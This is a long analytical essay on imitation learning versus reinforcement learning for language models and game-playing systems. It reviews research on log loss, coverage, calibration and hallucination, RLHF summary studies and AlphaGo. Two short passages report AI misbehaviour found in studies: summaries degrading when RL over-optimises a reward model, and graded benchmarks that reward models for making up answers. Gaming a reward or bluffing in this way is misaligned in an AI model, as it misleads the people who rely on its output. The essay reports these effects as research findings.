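*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in general terms. It argues that supervised fine-tuning lacks this effect because, with no reward to show which features of a demonstration matter, the model has to treat all tokens as equally informative. This is slightly overstated. If half the writers put "hence" and half put "so", and the model already gives each a probability of 0.5, the pushes cancel under log loss as well. But log loss can't filter out a real pattern that happens to be irrelevant, such as a group of writers who nearly always put "hence", so the model learns the pattern and has to store it. For learning the sign itself, log loss is more efficient than training with a reward, because every correct solution pushes the right way and the model doesn't have to find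 one first.

Morris and colleagues then tested how small a change could improve a model's maths. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a small set of added numbers that adjust its existing weights. Before this training, the model scored 76 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the score to 91 per cent with RL and 83 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95 per cent and fine-tuning 84 per cent. In general, fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

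In this experiment, bits do not measure ability. The RL run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, and everything it learned from the 90,000 pass/fail results went into 208 bits. On harder material, training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Practitioners already work on similar assumptions. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a manual for its training library, repeats advice that RL can work with few added parameters because it extracts only about one bit per attempt.

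Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Morris and colleagues also list a GSM8K score of 88.2 for the same model before training, under another group's settings, which suggests that part of the jump from 76 comes from adapting to the test's format. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The fine-tuning used fixed solutions from the dataset, and they accept that results might differ if the model generated the text itself, a method between imitation and RL. The experiment shows that a very small change to a strong model can raise its score a lot, and that RL finds this change from a signal with less irrelevant detail. It does not show that RL teaches more than imitation.

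A more direct way to value the bits is to divide a fixed compute budget between the two kinds of training and see which split works best. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess. They pretrained models on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. For each of four model sizes, they looked for the split that gave the best accuracy on a single try. With small budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for their smallest model.

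If the value of compute were proportional to the number of bits it delivers, it is hard to see how RL could deserve a third of the budget. However, chess puzzles are much shorter than the tasks Ord had in mind, so the difference in bits between pretraining and RL is smaller. The comparison also favours RL because the test used the same kind of puzzle that RL trained on. This fits Ord's explanation for RL's success. He suggests that because RL provides so little information, a model gets very good at what it trains on but gains little elsewhere. For example, DeepMind's early game-playing systems could be superhuman at Go and unable to play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind. A sceptic who measures one task at a time will therefore see RL's strengths but miss most of what the model gained from the extra bits in pretraining.

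### Loss as a predictor of task performance

In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues found that ranking their models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on medium-difficulty puzzles after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest, even though the loss came from predicting ordinary games rather than puzzles. This suggests that the signal about the task was not hopelessly diluted. The relationship was looser for accuracy before RL.

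Chess records are unusually clean data. The models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, with four tokens per move and no prose, so there were few incidental details to take up capacity. But Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The longer they pretrained it, the lower its loss and the higher its maths scores after RL. In both cases the data was mainly about the task, which is where loss should work best according to the dilution argument.

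Correlations like these are also easy to find when the models differ a lot. A model with fifty times the parameters and more data will be better at almost everything, including skills unrelated to each other. Comparing models with nearly the same loss is a stricter test, and here the relationship weakens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only one pretraining setting, weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. One version of OLMo-2-1B reached a loss of 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with the worse losses did noticeably better, even though the largest difference in loss was about 0.1 nats per token, ten times the stylistic gain in the 500-token example.

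Reversals of this kind appeared in three of the study's five groups of models, although lower loss still tended to go with better results overall. The likely reason, given in the paper's title, is that loss measures only how well a model predicts now. It doesn't measure how easily further training can change the model, which is what developers mostly care about when they choose a base model.

One alternative is to measure success directly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran RL on a series of early checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. Checkpoints with higher pass@k on the test problems before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. The study suggests using pass@k to predict whether RL will be worthwhile, since measuring it takes little compute. Unlike log loss, pass@k ignores style, so a solution with the right answer counts the same whether it uses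 "hence" or "so".

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical account of what lies between the loss and pass@k. They start from several earlier studies in which a better next-token predictor did not turn into a better model after further training. The missing link, in their view, is whether the model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution of responses in the human data and $\hat\pi$ for the model. Their measure is

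$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, is the fraction of human responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to give than people are. Despite its name, it measures gaps in coverage, so lower is better. The number $N$ represents how many attempts the user can make.

Log loss depends on the same ratio through the average of its logarithm, which is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's and the part of the loss that a better model could remove. This average can be low even when the ratio is enormous on a few problems. Suppose every problem has one right answer, which people always give. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/20 on every problem. Model B is always right on 90 per cent of the problems, and on the rest it gives the right answer a probability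 of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. The average is $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, for A and $0.1\times20$, or 2 nats, for B. B has the lower loss and does far better on a single try, solving 90 per cent of the problems against A's 5 per cent. As in the earlier pass@k example, the order reverses with 100 attempts and a reliable checker. A then solves over 99 per cent of the problems, while B still solves 90 per cent.

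Choosing by loss would thus give the right model for a user who asks once, but the wrong one for a user who can check several answers. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor with many, where a lower loss could even go with less success.

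The length of the response matters as well. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a small mismatch at each token becomes a large one over a long text. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

which suggests that reducing the failures to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon}$ attempts. For a model whose only fault is the 5 nats of style in the 500-token example, and a target of 10 per cent, this comes to $e^{50}$, or around $5\times10^{21}$ attempts. Nobody needs that many tries to get past a preference for "so". The bound is correct but can be wildly pessimistic. When Chen and colleagues trained models on graph problems of three different lengths, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length and the coverage profile did not grow at all.

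Their main theorem explains why likelihood training does better than its loss suggests. If a model makes 10 per cent of human responses at least 1,000 times too unlikely, a training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 1,000 such responses. On each one, the model's log-probability is at least $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, lower than under the true human distribution, so the total deficit is at least about 6,900 nats. The model could have the highest likelihood only if it made up this deficit on the remaining examples, and there are statistical limits to how far any model can exceed the true distribution's likelihood on data drawn from that distribution. With enough data, then, the model with the highest likelihood can't make many human responses far too unlikely. The resulting bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ shrinks as the dataset grows and does not depend explicitly on response length.

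This can hold even when the loss is infinite. If people give a certain response once in 1,000 cases, a training set of 500 examples has a 61 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that matches the frequencies in its data will then give that response zero probability, and its expected loss on new data will be infinite, even though the error affects only one case in 1,000.

For one simple class of models, Chen and colleagues also show that the amount of data required depends on the number of "pivotal" tokens, meaning those that are still uncertain given the text before them, rather than on the total length. This favors likelihood training, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. But some pivotal tokens are irrelevant to the task, such as the choice between "hence" and "so". The theorem is about matching what people wrote, so a correct solution in the wrong style can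 still count as a gap between the model and the human text.

These results weaken the dilution argument more as an objection to the elicitation claim than as an objection to the unaided claim. Likelihood training tends to keep good responses probable enough to turn up in repeated sampling, which mainly helps a user who has a way to check them. Developers often choose between checkpoints by their loss, but Chen and colleagues found that a tournament comparing candidates in pairs, with rules designed to favour coverage, picked models with better pass@N than the ones with the lowest KL divergence.

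The guarantee is useful only if the human data contains successful responses at a reasonable rate, because covering failed attempts doesn't help a model do the task. The theorem also applies only to the model with the highest possible likelihood, and Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of basic gradient descent can fall short of that model on long sequences unless the developer rescales the updates. The theorem further assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the human distribution exactly. Without that assumption, gaps in coverage may remain however much data there is, and their size can depend on how far the best available model is from the human distribution.

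## What log loss does when the model cannot match its data

The coverage theorem assumes that the model matches human behaviour exactly, which real models don't do. In his essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that an imitator that can't quite match people could do the task much worse than it is able to, not just slightly worse than they do. His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks.

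### The block-stacking robot

A person demonstrates stacking blocks many times. In 95 per cent of her attempts she stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after she adds the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as she does. A user who wants stacked blocks would want the robot to take the 10 seconds. However, the person never stacks that slowly, so a slow success doesn't resemble anything in the data.

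Let $h(y)$ be the human's probability of an outcome $y$ (fast success, slow success or collapse) and $m(y)$ the robot's. KL divergence can run in either direction:

$$D(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_y h(y)\ln\frac{h(y)}{m(y)}\qquad\qquad D(m\,\|\,h)=\sum_y m(y)\ln\frac{m(y)}{h(y)}$$

Forward KL, on the left, averages over the human's attempts and is the part of the log loss that training can reduce. Reverse KL, on the right, averages over the robot's attempts.

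The human fails 5 per cent of the time, so a robot that always fails has a reverse KL of $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, its reverse KL is infinite, because the human never stacks them slowly.

Forward KL can't rank the robot's policies without an extra assumption. The human's data includes fast successes, which the robot never achieves, so every policy has infinite log loss on that data. Trained models rarely give any outcome a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the robot's probability of a fast success is one in a million.

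| What the robot does otherwise | Log loss (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 13.12 | 3.00 |
| Fails 5% of the time, stacks slowly 95% | 13.27 | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite |

The robot that always fails scores best in both columns, but under log loss it beats the robot that usually succeeds by only 0.15 nats. That difference comes entirely from the human's rare collapses, which the robot that always fails predicts almost perfectly. Slow successes never appear in the data, so any probability a robot gives them is wasted.

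*Against mimicry* adds that the robot is also hardest to tell apart from the human when it always fails, though the effect is small. If half the attempts come from each, a judge who attributes every collapse to the robot is right 97.5 per cent of the time, whereas a slow stack would identify the robot every time.

### What the example assumes

The example proves that copying someone as closely as possible and doing the task as well as possible can require opposite behaviour, even from a machine that can do the task. More data from her would not help, because it would still contain no slow successes. The example does not show how often imitators end up in this position, which depends on three assumptions.

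In this example, the robot has to copy the demonstrator's speed as well as her moves. If the engineer had recorded only which block she moved and where she put it, fast and slow successes would count as the same outcome, and the best imitator would succeed 95 per cent of the time. The engineer could also have her operate the robot's own arm by remote control, so that her successes would take 10 seconds too. Remote control deals with a weak arm, but not with a model that is too small, has too little data or gets stuck during training.

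Another assumption is that the loss gives no credit for near misses. Under log loss, a slow stack is no closer to a fast stack than a collapse is. Under a measure such as Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two outcomes are, the slow stack could count as the better copy. But someone would have to define that distance, which is easy for blocks and nearly as hard as writing a score for the task when the outcomes are essays or proofs.

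Finally, the example assumes that the human never stacks slowly. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of her attempts were slow successes, 94 per cent were fast successes and 5 per cent were collapses. Both divergences would then be lowest when the robot kept her ratio of one slow success to five collapses, so it would succeed a sixth of the time. If the user could run the robot 20 times and check whether the pile stands, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Elicitation can therefore make up for a low success rate, but only if the imitator sometimes produces the right behaviour.

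In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of using imitation to make AI safe, the person who started the discussion replied to Christiano that a good approximation to ideal prediction will learn every human ability that it is able to learn. He saw the complaint that the robot should simply solve the task as just a wish for a safe and more capable kind of AI. His reply is a reasonable defence of imitation's safety, but it gives up the claim that imitation is competitive.

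Christiano fell back on maximisation, which he called "the only one which we really understand at the moment". A developer could infer the human's goal from her behaviour and train the robot to achieve it, or have a rater score how well each action carries out the intended behaviour and train the robot to raise that score. Under either method, the robot does better by stacking slowly than by letting the stack collapse. He still thought it was worth trying to repair imitation, because maximisation has safety problems of its own.

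*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes one repair. Another AI system, the evaluator, looks at each attempt and guesses whether the human or the robot made it. The robot tries to pass for the human, and the human tries to pass for the robot while still completing the task every time. In the block example, the human would slow down to 10 seconds, giving the robot successes to copy. The method fails if there is no way of doing the task that both can manage. For instance, if the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot can't learn to move from her. The method also requires people to produce demonstrations specifically for the robot, so naturally occurring data can't be used.

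### Spreading and concentrating probability

A language model can be in the robot's position because it can't see enough of the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose half the sentences in the data are "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and the other half are the same with "He" and "his". After "out of", the model can't tell how the sentence began, so it has to guess between "her" and "his" and will be wrong half the time.

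Suppose that 1 per cent of writers, whichever pronoun they started with, end with "out of control". That ending is correct after either pronoun, so a model rewarded for sensible sentences would use it every time. As on the 60/40 question, log loss is lowest when the model copies the proportions in the data, so a model trained on log loss will write the wrong pronoun 49.5 per cent of the time.

The two directions of KL divergence gave the same answer in the robot example, but here they give different ones. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever writes "his mind" after "She", so it is lowest when the model always writes "control". Broadly, forward KL is high when the model leaves out something people do, and reverse KL is high when the model does something people wouldn't. A model that can match people exactly brings both to zero. With a weaker model, log loss makes it spread its probability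 to cover everything in the data, while reward makes it concentrate its probability on whatever works.

A developer can't calculate reverse KL from a collection of human text alone, though it may sound like the better target for an imitator. The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely a person would have been to write what the model wrote.

A modern language model sees the start of the sentence and gets the pronoun right, so more capable models avoid this particular problem. Similar problems can remain on harder material. Experts often leave out steps they find obvious when they write a proof. A weaker model that copies the style will skip those steps too, and may get them wrong, when it could have succeeded by a longer route that experts rarely write down. The very long solutions that DeepSeek's models learned to write under RL look a lot like the robot's slow stack.

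### The most probable text

The text a likelihood-trained model produces depends on how the user chooses tokens from its probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods by having GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. The paper reports perplexity, $e$ raised to the average log loss per token. The table converts these figures back to log loss, as measured by GPT-2 itself, and gives the share of passages that ended in a repeating loop.

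| Source of the text | Log loss per token (nats) | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at every step | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which keeps the 16 most probable partial texts | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the model's full probabilities | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Text to which the model assigns a very high probability is therefore much worse than human text. This would be partly true even if the model imitated people perfectly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the most probable sequence is not a typical one. If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but the chance of that is about two in ten billion. A typical result has about 80 heads. Similarly, people often choose a word other than the most predictable one. Holtzman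 and colleagues suspect that people do this to avoid stating the obvious.

Plain sampling should work well if the model matches its data, but the sampled text was incoherent, even though it did not loop. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a small probability but together have too much. If a model puts 0.5 per cent of its probability at each step on tokens that make no sense there, its log loss rises by only 0.005 nats per token. But over 200 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 63 per cent, and a single one can make the rest of the passage incoherent. The log loss rises far more when the model rules out a word that a person then uses.

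Nucleus sampling removes the tail of unlikely tokens by sampling, at each step, only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 95 per cent. The resulting text had nearly the same log loss as human text and rarely got stuck repeating itself. It also scored 0.97 on a combined measure of quality and diversity, against 0.67 for plain sampling. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting off tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

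All these methods are forms of elicitation. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that they leave the real fault in place, which is that likelihood training itself gives too much probability to repeats and common words. Welleck and colleagues added a training term against repetition, and human judges preferred the resulting model's text with beam search to text from nucleus sampling. The model's perplexity hardly changed, so log loss had not revealed the fault.

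Translation has a more extreme version of the same problem. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for a translation model's most probable output. For more than half the sentences, that output was empty. An empty translation can be the most probable output even when the model rarely produces it. If 1,000 good translations share the probability about equally, each has about 0.1 per cent, so an empty translation with 0.2 per cent is the most probable output even though it would appear about once in 500 samples.

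*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found the same pattern in larger models based on Meta's LLaMA. When the request was open-ended, the most probable answer was often empty or a repeat of the prompt. Non-empty answers were often good, and the base model gave them mostly to factual questions with a single answer. Picking the most probable output is therefore sensible for eliciting facts but works poorly for open-ended writing such as essays.

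A model can also give a wrong answer because it is more probable than the correct one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. Before encoding, one word in each sentence was replaced with a similar but less likely one. Both models wrote the more likely sentence, with the original word, more often than the correct one. OpenAI had already trained both models with RLHF, so task training had not removed this tendency at that time.

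### Calibration and false statements

A writer who gives someone's birthday usually knows it. A model that hasn't learned the date can't match the writer, but it can acceptably say "I don't know". Like the slow stack, that answer is rare in the data, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write about it.

If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the correct date is $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats. If it puts 99 per cent of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. Log loss is therefore lower for the model that makes up a date, even though that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

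Kalai and colleagues show that this is a general result of good prediction. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance. They use a weak version of this. Take all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare their total probability under the model with their total frequency in the data. If the model gives them 30 per cent and the data 40, raising all their probabilities together would lower the log loss. Training should therefore continue until the difference, $\delta$, is close to zero. Their bound for a model trained on entirely true text is

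$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and $e$ is how often the model would misclassify statements if we used its probabilities to judge their validity on a test that is half valid and half false. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as arbitrary dates, $e$ can approach one half, and $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because there are hundreds of wrong dates for each right one. A calibrated model will then be wrong nearly every time.

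The bound also roughly predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic ones such as arithmetic.

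According to Kalai and colleagues, such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it isn't calibrated in their sense and would have a very high log loss. Reinforcement learning can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

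However, a reward doesn't automatically favour honesty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They suggest subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule. With a penalty of 9 points, a guess beats "I don't know" only when it has a more than 90 per cent chance of being right.

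Imitation could produce the same behaviour if the demonstrations contained "I don't know" wherever the model lacked the fact. The demonstrator would have to find out what the model knows and answer as if she knew no more, which again means adapting the demonstrations to the model. Log loss is therefore compatible with an honest model, but ordinary text written by people who know more than the model will tend to teach it to bluff.

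### Early comparisons in language

Several experiments between 2016 and 2022 compared likelihood training with training on a score or on human preferences. The models are obsolete, but these experiments shaped the belief that imitation performs worse.

The earliest, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), is a counter-example. Google trained the system by log-likelihood and then refined it with RL, using a reward based on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. On English to French, a combination of eight models scored 40.35 BLEU before RL and 41.16 after. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The system's average was 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after, compared with 4.82 for human translations.

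The Google team suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU didn't match what people value. They left RL out of their experiments on the company's much larger datasets. On those datasets, likelihood training alone came close to human translators for some language pairs, scoring 5.43 against the humans' 5.50 for English to Spanish. So maximising a score doesn't improve on imitation if the score doesn't measure what people care about.

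Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used people's judgements instead. They first trained supervised models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then used RLHF to train the summariser further on paid labellers' choices between pairs of summaries, with a reverse KL penalty to keep it close to the supervised model.

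Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit posters' own 61 per cent of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43 per cent. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. Labellers gave full marks to 45 per cent of the summaries from the feedback model of that size, 20 per cent of those from the supervised model, and 23 per cent of the posters' own.

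The supervised model was therefore nearly as good as the people it copied, unlike the block-stacking robot, which did far worse than its demonstrator. The quality of the demonstrations more easily explains much of the gap, since Reddit users wrote them casually, whereas the labellers had careful instructions. The feedback took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues said they couldn't also afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Their experiment shows that people's judgements are useful, but not that they are more useful than equally expensive demonstrations.

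It also shows that log-probability is a poor measure of summary quality. When labellers compared two summaries from the feedback models, the supervised model's log-probability agreed with their choice no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62 per cent of the time. Larger supervised models were not reliably better at this. But when RL pushed the reward model's score too far, the summaries got worse, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

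*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained to score the better answer in a pair above the worse one, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It tested how well each model picked out good answers, using average log-probability as the imitation model's score. On tasks where answers are better or worse by degrees, such as summaries, preference training did much better, and the gap tended to widen with model size. On tasks where answers are right or wrong, such as code judged by whether it passes its tests, the two methods did about equally well.

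Askell and colleagues explain that an imitator has to learn either from only the best answers, which are few, or from many mediocre ones as well. It doesn't face this choice if every passing program counts as equally good. This fits the idea that log loss spreads probability over everything in the data, including the mediocre parts. But it seems to conflict with the later success of RL on exactly those tasks where a program can check the answer. This is probably because Askell and colleagues tested how well a model chooses between answers and did not run RL to improve how it writes them. Their code models had also seen a great deal of Python in pretraining, and they note that an experiment on maths problems with far less data had given a different result.

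Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied Stiennon's method to general requests, producing InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran RL. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but this compares a tuned model with a base model. In the comparison that matters here, against GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent of the time.

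This supports the top-up claim, with two qualifications. InstructGPT was trained on both the demonstrations and the rankings, so it had more human data than the supervised model. And a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not by how much, so a small but consistent improvement could produce a win rate of 73 per cent. This may explain how Christiano could call the differences between OpenAI's models modest.

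Compute was not the obstacle, since supervised fine-tuning and RL together added less than 2 per cent to the compute used in pretraining. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that for the largest models, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RL took 60.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that log loss was a bad guide to when to stop supervised training. The loss on held-out demonstrations rose after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, and the researchers trained for 16. Stopping at the lowest loss would have made imitation look weaker than it was.

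### Demonstrations and preferences on the same budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) made, on a small scale, the comparison that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied how many were demonstrations and how many were preferences between two answers. They did over 1,000 training runs and tested mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school maths.

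For the preferences, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one and is, in theory, a form of likelihood training. It needs no separate reward model and no new attempts from the model during training.

Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures of mostly preference data usually did best. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples that were three-quarters demonstrations. This is better evidence for the top-up claim than the InstructGPT result, because the extra preferences replaced demonstrations instead of adding to them.

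Counting examples assumes that a demonstration and a preference cost the same. For the maths data, which GPT-4o generated, a demonstration cost \$0.0023 and a preference \$0.0011, so equal spending would have favoured preferences even more. Human experts may charge quite differently. The study also covers only models under 10 billion parameters, trained separately for each task.

Training on preferences alone worked badly, especially in maths. The base models often answered with a single word or phrase, and preference training did little to teach them the required step-by-step format. Starting with demonstrations, even with less than 10 per cent of the budget, raised results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 per cent. Preference training can shift a model between things it already does, but a few demonstrations are a much quicker way to teach it something it hardly ever does.

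It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires RL. *Large Language Models* cites a test in which GPT-4 judged the Reddit summaries, and DPO had a win rate of about 61 per cent, against 57 for RL with a reward model. If that result holds, the imitator mainly lacked information about which answers are worse on that task, and a developer can supply that information without having the model search for reward.

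## Whether the demonstrators' level is a ceiling

Even with all the information it needs, a model that imitates people might do the task only as well as they do. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave this as a reason to do without human data, which they thought "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of models trained on it.

Board games offer the cleanest tests, because the results of games translate into a rating. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

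$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points. That comes to 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points and 91 per cent for a lead of 400. Ratings from different websites or tournaments don't compare well, so only differences within one pool of players mean much.

### Human moves and self-play in Go

DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, in two steps. It first trained a network by log loss to predict the moves in human expert games. It then trained a copy of that network further by policy gradient, rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. When the two networks played each other without lookahead, the copy won more than 80 per cent of the games, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

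The full program also looked ahead, using a network to suggest which moves were worth exploring. The human-trained network worked better for this than its stronger successor. DeepMind guessed that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on the single best one. This is what one might expect if training with log loss spreads probability across moves and training on reward concentrates it.

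AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games at all. It started with random moves and repeated this cycle:

1. In each position, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. This choice is usually much better than the network's first suggestion.
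3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner, and the improved network guides the next round of games.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's. The second term is log loss, so AlphaGo Zero is also trained by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which gets stronger as the network does.

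Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. They used the same loss, with $\pi_a$ set to 1 for the move the person played and less weight on predicting the winner. They then tested the networks on professional games.

| Network | Predicted the professional's move | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
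| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, larger | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves but far better at Go. It was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Both played with a search, so a lack of elicitation does not explain the human-trained network's losses. The evidence from Go therefore supports both the unaided claim and the elicitation claim.

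The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The demonstrators were amateurs, and a network trained on as many professional games would presumably have played better. The self-taught network also played 4.9 million games in three days and could have kept producing more. The experiment therefore compares a fixed stock of mediocre games with an unlimited supply of improving ones, which is a real advantage of self-play but is separate from the choice of loss.

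AlphaGo Zero's most famous result is less informative, because its network also had a better design. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games, the changes between AlphaGo Lee's design and AlphaGo Zero's were worth about 1,200 Elo points.

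AlphaGo Master is more useful for the top-up claim. It used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept some hand-designed inputs and began by imitating people before going on to RL. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting with imitation did not limit it to the human level. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858 and won their match by 89 games to 11. Zero's advantage might come from the absence of human games, the absence of hand-designed inputs or something else in the training.

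Much of this strength also comes from looking ahead during play. Without lookahead, the 40-day network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### Copying moves in chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. Its program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of each game and reached a superhuman level through self-play.

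*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program trained to predict what a person of a chosen skill level would play. It matches human moves much more often than earlier chess programs did. Separate versions cover different levels, including one trained on games between players rated 1,100 to 1,200 and another on games between players rated 1,900 to 2,000. Each version is meant to reproduce human mistakes as well as good moves. Maia shows that imitation can produce a player of roughly the level a developer wants, but it is poor evidence of how strong an imitator could be, because nobody was trying to make it strong.

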